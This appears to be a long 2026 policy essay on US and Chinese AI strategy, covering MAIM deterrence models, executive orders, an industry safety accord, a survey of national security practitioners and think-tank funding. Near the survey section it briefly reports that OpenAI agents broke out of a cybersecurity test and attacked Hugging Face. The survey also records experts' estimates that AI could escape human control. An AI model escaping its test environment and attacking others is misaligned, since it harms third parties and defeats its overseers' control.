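The first formal results from RAND are not very encouraging. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) modeled the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition increased instability. Cooperation became possible when he included dangers that build up for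 both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

Root's result gives some support to the prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects, but it counts against MAIM as a deterrent. A deterrent works when nobody has to carry out the threat, and in his basic model both countries carry it out. The result depends on the payoffs Root chose, however, and nobody knows the real ones. Writers still disagree widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war over AI "vary dramatically," and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) still cites MAIM's authors and critics together for their "different views."

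### Other ways to prevent an attack

Critics have proposed several alternatives, which try to change different parts of the saboteur's calculation.

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes reducing *L*, the loss a rival expects, by having the United States try to convince other governments that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage in AI against them. Partly convincing them might be enough. In the original example, cutting *L* from 100 to 70 lowers the left side to 10.5, just below the 11 on the right. But it is hard to trust a promise from a country that would soon be too powerful for anyone to punish. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI, so that it would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, though he doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint.

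Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and fortify those projects in case the promises fail. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. The plan depends on his belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country faces a single moment when it must act or be dominated. If he is wrong, the plan would make a dangerous project harder to stop. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, takes a similar approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts resilience ahead of both winning the race and slowing it down.

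*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for the United States to commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. It says this would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy." The United States would have difficulty adopting both this policy and MAIM without explaining why its own sabotage was legitimate but other states' was not.

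Abecassis and his colleagues at MIRI would rather remove the reason for an attack. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty for the kind of halt that Barnett and Scher favored, which would let people keep using today's safe applications. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and they see MAIM as a way to build that ability. The idea of using force to uphold a halt is older than MAIM. Abecassis begins his essay for MIRI by recalling that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

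## What serving officials did, and what security professionals told a 2026 survey

Serving officials work inside the defense and policy establishment and had the power to carry out these plans, but apart from chip rules, they mostly didn't. None of the main measures the US government took between November 2025 and December 2026 set up a project to build AGI or threatened to sabotage a rival's project.

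### The Genesis Mission

Of the measures serving officials took, the Genesis Mission looked most like a national project. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Officials also compared it to the Apollo program, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

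Under the order, the Energy Department builds a shared computing platform for scientists that connects the supercomputers at the national laboratories with cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. The department and its partners train models on the data, and AI agents then use the models to do parts of the research. A team looking for a better reactor material, for example, could have an agent propose candidates, test them in simulation and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory. The results would then improve the next round of proposals.

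The order never mentions AGI. It calls for "domain-specific foundation models" (models trained for particular sciences) and a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research. The platform might help a later AGI project, since the government could use the same supercomputers to train a general model, but that would require a new decision and new money.

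The energy secretary runs the mission, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Companies take part through research agreements, and the secretary must write rules on who owns the results. The order binds federal agencies and sets them deadlines. The secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges. But that deadline and several other duties depend on funding from Congress, and nobody can go to court to enforce the order. The Genesis Mission lacks the dedicated funding and the authority to sign multiyear contracts that the USCC had asked Congress for.

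### The Pentagon as a customer

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published an AI strategy in January 2026. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line as typical of the administration's approach. It also describes a national security memorandum that Trump signed in June, which told the Pentagon to deliver frontier models to troops and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

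Under both documents, companies build the models and the department decides what to use them for. The instructions bind the department's staff but not the companies, which can refuse the work. Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. If the government had owned the laboratory, no company could have refused, although researchers could still have quit.

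Members of Congress soon introduced bills to write restrictions like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to also bar AI from nuclear targeting.

### Review before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It sets up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before their release. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which had placed requirements on developers. PPC Land (2026) therefore described the new order as "a full circle," though Biden's requirements, unlike the new review, were mandatory.

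The government sets the standard for what counts as a "covered frontier model." A company that chooses to take part then works with officials to decide which partners get early access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The order's firm deadlines apply to the government. For example, officials responsible for national security systems and for military systems had 30 days to start strengthening their defenses.

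Companies were already deciding on their own who could use their models. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies, and on the day Trump signed the order it said it had added 150 organizations. The order let officials take part in these decisions, but only if the company invited them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Their support is weak evidence that the review will work, since they might also welcome an order that requires little of them. BGR noted the opposite worry, that a voluntary system will later become mandatory.

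### The accord of September 29

Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to iDNES.cz, each promised to adopt strong internal controls that track what its AI can do, form a team to run them, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the team. The agreement isn't legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. Robles reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

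The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor for model safety, and to announce how it will put controls in place, including some to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group.

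Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and the independent committee is part of the company's board. These terms give nobody outside the company the power to stop a training run or a release, without which a safety case is only advice.

Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But the law requires them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company that misleads investors. The accord has no comparable legal requirement or enforcer. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps a new law, and it's hard to say how much either threat would deter companies while the administration opposes regulation.

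### The Super Intelligence Force and the talks with China

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, knows the financial system well from running the SEC during Trump's first term. He had been director of national intelligence for only two months when Trump announced the force on October 4, 2026. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

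The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, its report is due on February 1, 2027, the day after the companies' standards. The force will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. Despite its name, it won't build anything, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that it will not work as a research laboratory.

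At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." The study of model control could lead to real limits on companies, but the force can only recommend them to the president.

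Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The USCC's commissioners would agree, but Clayton's force has so far left the effort to be first to companies.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Its job is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits that involve AI, with particular attention to misuse by foreign states and criminal groups, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Because prosecutors can send people to prison, this group has more coercive power behind it than Clayton's. However, it enforces existing law, and under its founding memo, it must also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation."

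Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in September and agreed that safety measures were needed, according to an iDNES.cz headline. Axios reported that the US government then announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. These could help with one of the problems MAIM raises, because a government that can ask about a strange event in a data center might be less likely to assume the worst. But they don't limit what either country may build.

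| Measure | Who builds the AI? | Who decides? | What is binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | National laboratories, with company partners | The energy secretary and the president's science adviser | Deadlines for agencies, some of which depend on funding |
| Pentagon strategy and security memorandum, January and June 2026 | Companies | The Pentagon, if companies accept its terms | Instructions to the Pentagon itself |
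| Review before release, June 2026 | Companies | Officials define the covered models, and companies choose whether to take part | Security tasks for agencies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies | Companies, with auditors they hire | Nothing in law |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | No change | The two governments | No limits on AI |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No change | The president, after the force reports | The force's own 120-day deadline |

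Most of these measures give government a smaller role in building and enforcement than the plans published by think tanks and the USCC. The chip rules are the main exception, since there the same administration was willing to tell companies what they could sell and to whom. The measures most resemble those plans in the threat they name, as officials repeatedly cited foreign competition to justify moving fast.

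### Who answered the IST survey

Official policy reflects what a president wants, but the people who carry it out may disagree. To learn their views, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, and at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They published the results in September.

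Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did. Those who had served had a median of ten years' experience, and nearly half of them had worked at the Defense Department. About a third had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. In Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute says her organization had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

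IST found its respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Just under a third of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. IST designed the survey to take about 30 to 50 minutes and offered $150 to those who completed it. More than 93 percent of respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, which is surely far above the share among all American officers and diplomats.

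The foreword claims that the sample size helped keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction." A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose the 239 people who didn't complete the survey were less worried about AI, and only 40 percent of them favored a policy that 61 percent of respondents favored. Support among everyone invited would then be about 47 percent, less than a majority. The 40 percent figure is hypothetical, but nothing in the survey rules it out.

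The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but the questions reflect both organizations' interest in catastrophic risks. IST also showed the answer options in a fixed order, which can make people more likely to choose some of them.

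### Racing and arms control

None of the survey's main policy findings comes from a direct question about a national project. The closest one asked which type of AI system respondents would prioritize:

| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 22% | 28% |
| High autonomy | 28% | 10% |

The system Aschenbrenner and the USCC had in mind belongs in the bottom right corner, which was by far the least popular choice. Respondents' reluctance doesn't seem to come from thinking AGI is far off, since their median guess for its arrival was 2032 and 80 percent expected it by 2035. Still, 38 percent chose one of the two general-purpose systems. Someone who wants the government to build a very capable AI that acts only on instructions could have picked the top right corner.

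A few respondents brought up the Manhattan Project in their written answers, and several said they would rather see the government and companies share information. They thought a Manhattan Project would make the government even more dependent on a few firms. That could well happen under the USCC's version, which relies on contracts, although supporters usually present such a project as a way for the state to gain control over those firms.

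Respondents also doubted that the government had the staff for a bigger role. They complained about senior officials without technical expertise and about "no independent capacity for evaluation," which left agencies to take companies' claims on trust. This is a problem for almost any government-centered plan, because an agency that can't test a model can't run an AGI project safely, enforce a license or tell whether a Chinese system has crossed a red line. It is also a reason to start with the 2024 proposal by Zelikow and his coauthors to give the government its own ability to assess AI threats.

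On the pace of development, 38 percent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29 percent did the same for speed. The foreword describes these views as "already tilted toward caution," but with 111 respondents, the gap between 32 and 29 percent is three or four people. The gap is wider at the extremes, where 12 percent strongly prioritized safety and 2 percent strongly prioritized speed. Few respondents would have been enthusiastic about the Pentagon's January strategy, which warned about not moving fast enough.

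The clearest support for government action was on arms control. When asked whether the United States should pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 17 percent weren't sure. Fourteen people chose "other," and most gave qualified support, either doubting enforcement or wanting to begin with non-binding norms. An agreement on weapons could cover drones or missiles without restricting AGI training, so these answers don't show support for the halt that Barnett and Scher want.

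The respondents rated international coordination lowest among six ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, with 44 percent considering it effective. Perhaps they thought arms control was worth attempting even if it would probably fail. They may also have found a treaty on weapons easier to imagine than one on software.

Testing and evaluation came first among the six. The report's summary gives the share who rated it highly as 79 percent, but the detailed finding gives 74 percent. For technical safeguards, the corresponding figures are 74 and 69 percent. The summary most likely leaves out people who answered "unsure," which would explain both gaps if about 6 or 7 percent of respondents gave that answer. The ranking is the same in both sets of figures.

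A majority (54 percent) also thought AI would increase the risk of escalation with China, while 7 percent thought AI would reduce it. Both supporters and critics of MAIM could cite this result, which fits the prediction that states will come to see each other's AI as a threat but gives little support to the hope that the threat will keep the peace. Among the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons experts who answered a separate set of questions, 72 percent wanted confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about AI in nuclear command systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

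The same release reports that 93 percent of the cybersecurity respondents favored mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks. Only 42 people answered that part of the survey, and it covered only cybersecurity. Even so, the administration chose voluntary commitments, whereas nearly all of these specialists wanted binding rules.

### How much risk they would accept for leadership

The result that IST publicized most bears directly on the case for a race. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each answer, such as 1 percent to under 5 percent.

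Only 56 of the 111 gave concrete answers to both. The percentages in the report imply these numbers:

| Estimated risk, compared with the risk they would accept | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figure of 61 percent who put the risk at or above their own limit. But the middle row is ambiguous, because someone who thought the risk was 1 percent and would accept 4 percent would have given the same answer to both questions and been counted as at the limit despite being well below it. Only 25 people clearly thought the risk was too high, which is less than half of the 56 and under a quarter of everyone surveyed.

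Not everyone gave two concrete answers. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to set a limit, and they may have been more or less alarmed than the rest. The foreword says that "a majority of respondents" had reached or passed their limit, but the 34 people in the first two rows are 31 percent of the sample.

Some public statements about the survey stretched the results further. IST's release says "33% expected" AI to escape human control within ten years. In the report, 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave, so the typical respondent thought it would probably not happen. The middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili went further than the release, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

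The survey suggests that many experienced security professionals who think about AI believe the risks are high enough to question an AI race, though they disagree widely about how high the risks are. IST had no comparison group of similar people who had never served in government, so the survey can't show whether government service is related to these views. Surveys of AI researchers exist, but their questions were different.

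The survey also closed on July 15, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. Respondents would probably have been more worried, but that could have led them to support a halt, tougher rules for companies or a federal takeover.

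## The careers, funders and mandates behind the plans

Most people who answered the IST survey had worked for the US government. The best-known AI plans come from a more mixed group. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Wang had never held a government post when they published theirs, whereas Zelikow had spent years in the White House and the State Department.

A few people also worked on more than one plan. Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, co-wrote the MAIM paper and was one of Zelikow's coauthors. Jason Matheny, another Zelikow coauthor, had been an NSCAI commissioner, founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House before he became head of RAND. Because several plans share authors, they aren't separate pieces of evidence in a count of how many came from insiders.

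### Who the authors are and who pays them

The table lists ties to the defense and policy establishment, as well as private donors and commercial interests, because any of these could explain why someone favors a plan. Except for those labeled "alleged," the entries are on the public record or have been reported in the press.

| Author or publisher | Government career | Funder, commission or mandate | Commercial interest |
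|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chaired the NSCAI and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board | Mandate from Congress for the NSCAI; pays for much of his own policy work | Former head of Google; invests in AI companies |
| Alexandr Wang | None | None known | Ran Scale AI, an Army contractor; joined Meta in 2025 |
| Dan Hendrycks | None | Center for AI Safety, which has had grants from Open Philanthropy | Advises xAI and has advised Scale AI, for a token dollar |
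| Leopold Aschenbrenner | None | None known | Runs an investment fund that bets on AI |
| Philip Zelikow | White House and State Department; ran the 9/11 Commission's staff | Hoover Institution | None known |
| NSCAI commissioners | Former defense officials, scientists and executives | Mandate from Congress | Some worked for companies that sell to the Pentagon |
| USCC commissioners | Many former officials and congressional staff | Mandate from Congress, whose leaders appoint them | Jacob Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive |
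| RAND | Employs many former officials | Pentagon and other agencies; Open Philanthropy | Sells research to the government |
| CSET | Matheny had run a research agency for US intelligence | Open Philanthropy | Alleged: helping Anthropic, in which its main donor had invested |
| CNAS | Two former Pentagon officials founded it | Defense contractors, foreign governments, Open Philanthropy | Alleged: shaping its advice to suit donors |
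| Gladstone AI | One author had led AI policy at the Pentagon | State Department commission | Consulting firm with government clients |

Schmidt had the most complicated interests. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and funds linked to him had invested in dozens of AI companies while he chaired the NSCAI, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. His commission was also unusually successful, with more than 100 of its recommendations becoming law in 2021, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

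Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had an executive on the NSCAI. In 2022, the year after it finished, the Pentagon chose the same four companies for a cloud-computing contract that Toh and Ayoub value at up to $9 billion. The overlap is probably less suspicious than it looks, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had already bid for an earlier version of the contract in 2018, and few other American companies could have done the work. Still, these executives had advised the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while working for companies that would make money if it did.

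Helberg was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, when he voted for the USCC's AGI program. Palantir sells software that helps the military combine its data and choose targets. In fiscal year 2025, its defense revenue was $903 million, and the Army signed an agreement with it worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir can profit from a government that buys more AI without building AGI itself, because the military already gets access to Anthropic's models partly through Palantir's systems. But the idea was Kuiken's and the vote on the report was unanimous, so Helberg's job alone can't explain the recommendation. He later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state.

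Kuiken had a more typical career for a commissioner. ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller, says Kuiken spent two decades working in Congress. He worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee and advised Senator Chuck Schumer, who later appointed him, on national security. Miller, who was House Speaker Mike Johnson's choice, runs China Beige Book, which sells data on the Chinese economy. Congressional leaders of both parties thus appoint people they know or whose work they trust, so they probably choose commissioners whose existing views they find congenial.

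The USCC's mandate narrows its focus further. Congress created the commission while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Kuiken said its job was to monitor both China and the executive branch. Miller described it as a lookout for distant problems that busy legislators miss. A body with that job will tend to find threats from China because that is what it was asked to look for. Miller also told ChinaTalk that the commission's staff often tell commissioners when the evidence won't support a claim. If so, that check worked poorly in 2024, when Lovely found no evidence in the commission's report that China was racing to build AGI.

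Wang had a large defense customer when he signed the MAIM paper. The Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on Scale AI's data labeling, in which workers sort and tag raw data so that an AI system can learn from it. In 2025 the company also won a Pentagon contract to test language models in mission planning. These contracts gave Wang a reason to want more military spending on AI, but it is hard to see what Scale AI would gain from MAIM in particular, since under it AI projects would have to remain vulnerable to attack. Aschenbrenner's fund makes money if investment in AI keeps growing, and a national project could either speed up that growth or take the best companies away from investors.

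Of these plans, Gladstone AI's has the clearest tie to a government client. In October 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau commissioned a $250,000 report from the small consulting firm on the national security risks of advanced AI. The firm published its plan in March 2024, proposing legal limits on the computing power companies may use to train a model. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that agencies often order such work when they lack the expertise. He also said the firm had taken no outside funding. Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, had left to start a political fundraising committee for AI safety, which he launched the day the report appeared. Harris said Gladstone had no part in the timing.

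Beall's campaign suggests that he believed what he had written. It doesn't show whether the State Department wanted those conclusions, and the report carried a notice that its views were not the department's. But the department's commission guaranteed that the report would be written for a government, deal with security, and propose things a government could do.

### From CSET to the White House

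CSET's analysts influenced policy more directly than any other authors in the table, because several joined the government while officials were writing the chip controls. Matheny founded the center in 2019, after running IARPA, which funds long-range research for American intelligence agencies. Saif Khan wrote much of its work on chips, including its 2020 study of exports to China. Ben Buchanan directed its project on AI and cybersecurity.

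In March 2021 Matheny took the first of several senior posts in the Biden White House. He then brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, according to government documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

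Khan also moved from CSET into the administration, working on technology policy at the National Security Council and later the Commerce Department. Matheny left the White House in June 2022 to run RAND, four months before BIS issued the first of its major export rules. Buchanan stayed, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. After the Biden administration ended, Khan joined the Institute for Progress and co-wrote its 2026 recommendations.

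The career path ran from a think tank that explained how chip controls could work, to the government offices that imposed them, and back to think tanks that defend them. The main steps are on the public record, but the claim that money explains them is an allegation.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, as the Washington Examiner points out. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls, in which it has a commercial interest because they leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips.

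Open Philanthropy paid to set up CSET in 2019, and Khan published his export study in 2020, before Anthropic was founded in 2021. A wish to help Anthropic therefore can't be why CSET's analysts began to favor chip controls, though it could have given their donor another reason to support them later. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if the company does well.

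The Trump administration dropped only the diffusion rule, so officials with no connection to CSET chose to keep much of what its former analysts had helped to write. The Examiner article also wrongly suggests that the administration undid the policy Buchanan had worked on by rescinding "the rule restricting chip exports."

### Senator Cruz's charge

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into federal agencies' use of staff from outside organizations. He wrote to four agencies about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had given the government more than 100 tasks. The White House said agencies had met the order's deadlines so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that workers supplied by outside organizations had done the rest of the work. In his letter to the commerce secretary,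 published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited "reasonable concerns" that these workers were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people."

He named Schmidt and Moskovitz as funders but didn't name CSET. His subject was the executive order, not the chip rules, although later coverage has conflated the two. He based the charge on press reports and asked the agencies for names, job descriptions and contracts within two weeks. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so the secrecy he complained about was real, but it also prevented him from showing how many borrowed staff there were or what they had done.

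Two steps in Cruz's argument are weak. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* repeats a newspaper's claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of people at the National Security Council and elsewhere. Documents published since then show that taxpayers covered the cost in Buchanan's case. Cruz also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, but a foundation isn't a technology company, and Schmidt had left Google's parent years earlier. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the donors were acting for the companies.

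Cruz had better evidence for his claims about fellowships. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that trains people for technology policy jobs, can pay its fellows while they work in government. It has placed nine in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The institute says it has no policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for their opinions. Another Republican senator, Chuck Grassley, asked the White House science office for records about fellows whose salaries came from the Federation of American Scientists, and noted that the federation had ties to Schmidt.

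Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. A more general reply is that a shared employer doesn't show that donors dictated anyone's views. Donors often give to people who already agree with them, as the Examiner acknowledged in its article.

This reply about selection probably describes CSET well. Matheny and Khan didn't need instructions to argue for something they had studied for years. Even if they took no orders, the donor still had a good deal of influence. When a new administration wanted people who understood both AI and export law, one of the few places to find them was a center that a single foundation had paid to create. A different foundation might have given the administration different experts to choose from.

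### Defense money and AI-risk money

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, has compiled the best public figures on who pays the others. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* reported on donations to 50 leading American think tanks over the previous five years:

| Source, 2019 to 2023 | At least | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $1.49 billion | RAND, with more than $1.4 billion |
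| Foreign governments | $110 million | Atlantic Council, $20.8 million |
| Large defense contractors | $34.7 million | Atlantic Council, $10.2 million; CNAS, $6.6 million; CSIS, $4.1 million |

The true totals are higher because Quincy used the bottom of the range for the many think tanks that publish only ranges for each gift, and because 18 of the 50 reveal almost nothing about their donors.

RAND accounts for about 94 percent of the government money. The other 49 think tanks shared roughly $90 million at most over five years, so it would be misleading to describe the whole sector as dependent on Pentagon money. RAND's money mostly pays for studies that federal agencies order. To protect that role, RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Defense Department.

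Quincy argues for military restraint and says it aims to expose the dangers of "an overly militarized American foreign policy." One of its articles is titled *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks?* Its start-up money came mainly from George Soros and Charles Koch, according to Truthdig's *How the Military-Industrial Complex Sets Media Narratives on Ukraine*. Quincy's sums come from the think tanks' own disclosures, so its views and funding don't make them wrong, but those views and funding affected what it chose to count. Its tracker covers governments and defense companies but leaves out foundations. Including foundations would have made the picture of AI policy look quite different.

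Open Philanthropy is the most important of these foundations. It has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of the movement's members rank an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers facing humanity. Over three years, Open Philanthropy gave CSET nearly three times as much as the disclosed donations from defense companies on Quincy's list to all 50 think tanks over five years. In 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biological threats, according to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. That was small compared with the roughly $280 million a year that RAND got from the government, but it was probably a much larger share of what RAND spent on the risks of advanced AI.

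The RAND grants drew criticism inside RAND and in Congress because senior RAND staff had helped with Biden's executive order the same year. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarizes the questions Cruz sent Matheny in September 2024 about RAND's part in drafting the order. Critics allege that the grants shaped the advice, but only the grants and the advice themselves are documented.

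Open Philanthropy has also funded AI work at CNAS and much of the Center for AI Safety's early growth, and in 2020 it gave MIRI a $7.7 million grant. People at these organizations went on to recommend quite different plans: chip controls, deterrence by sabotage, and a worldwide halt. Open Philanthropy's funding therefore seems a poor guide to which plan an author will choose, though all three would require governments to do a great deal.

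These grants make it hard to blame the Pentagon for the plans. CNAS takes money from arms companies and from a foundation worried about AI, and both have reasons to like a paper that treats AI as a national security issue. If CNAS publishes such a paper, readers can't tell from its donor list which of them influenced it, if either did.

### Whether funding changes what think tanks write

The most detailed study of how donors affect security think tanks is about nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas published it in an academic journal in 2022 and describe it in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They looked up the donors of 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and the managers who award grants. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that work on nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence,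 or from both.

The interviews revealed three kinds of influence:

- Censorship was rare. One analyst said that a project ended after a major funder intervened.
- Self-censorship was common. Most of the analysts admitted to softening arguments or avoiding topics so as not to offend a donor.
- Donors had the most influence, the two researchers concluded, through their choice of which institutes and questions to pay for.

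One grant manager at a nuclear weapons contractor said they weren't much interested in the research. The company paid because the association improved its reputation, and it hoped the think tank would hesitate before criticizing it. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) recounts a harsher case that an analyst described to the researchers. An entire institution went bankrupt when a government protected by American nuclear weapons suddenly withdrew its money. The analyst was sure the government had acted for political reasons, because the institution had questioned nuclear deterrence.

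The interviews are good evidence that influence happens, because people were describing changes to their own work and had little to gain by admitting it. They can't show how large the effect is, since all 45 think tanks took the money and the study had no unfunded group to compare them with. The study doesn't claim that every funded analyst is biased. It says that contact with governments and companies can sometimes improve research, and it is more concerned with the field as a whole than with individual analysts.

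Suppose that 30 out of 100 analysts favor tighter chip controls, and a donor pays for a new center that hires 20 of those 30. Everyone at the center will support the controls, and journalists who call it will hear only that opinion, even though nobody has changed their mind or censored anything. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a report critical of CNAS, told Responsible Statecraft that censorship "becomes largely unnecessary" when an institution hires only people who agree with the censor.

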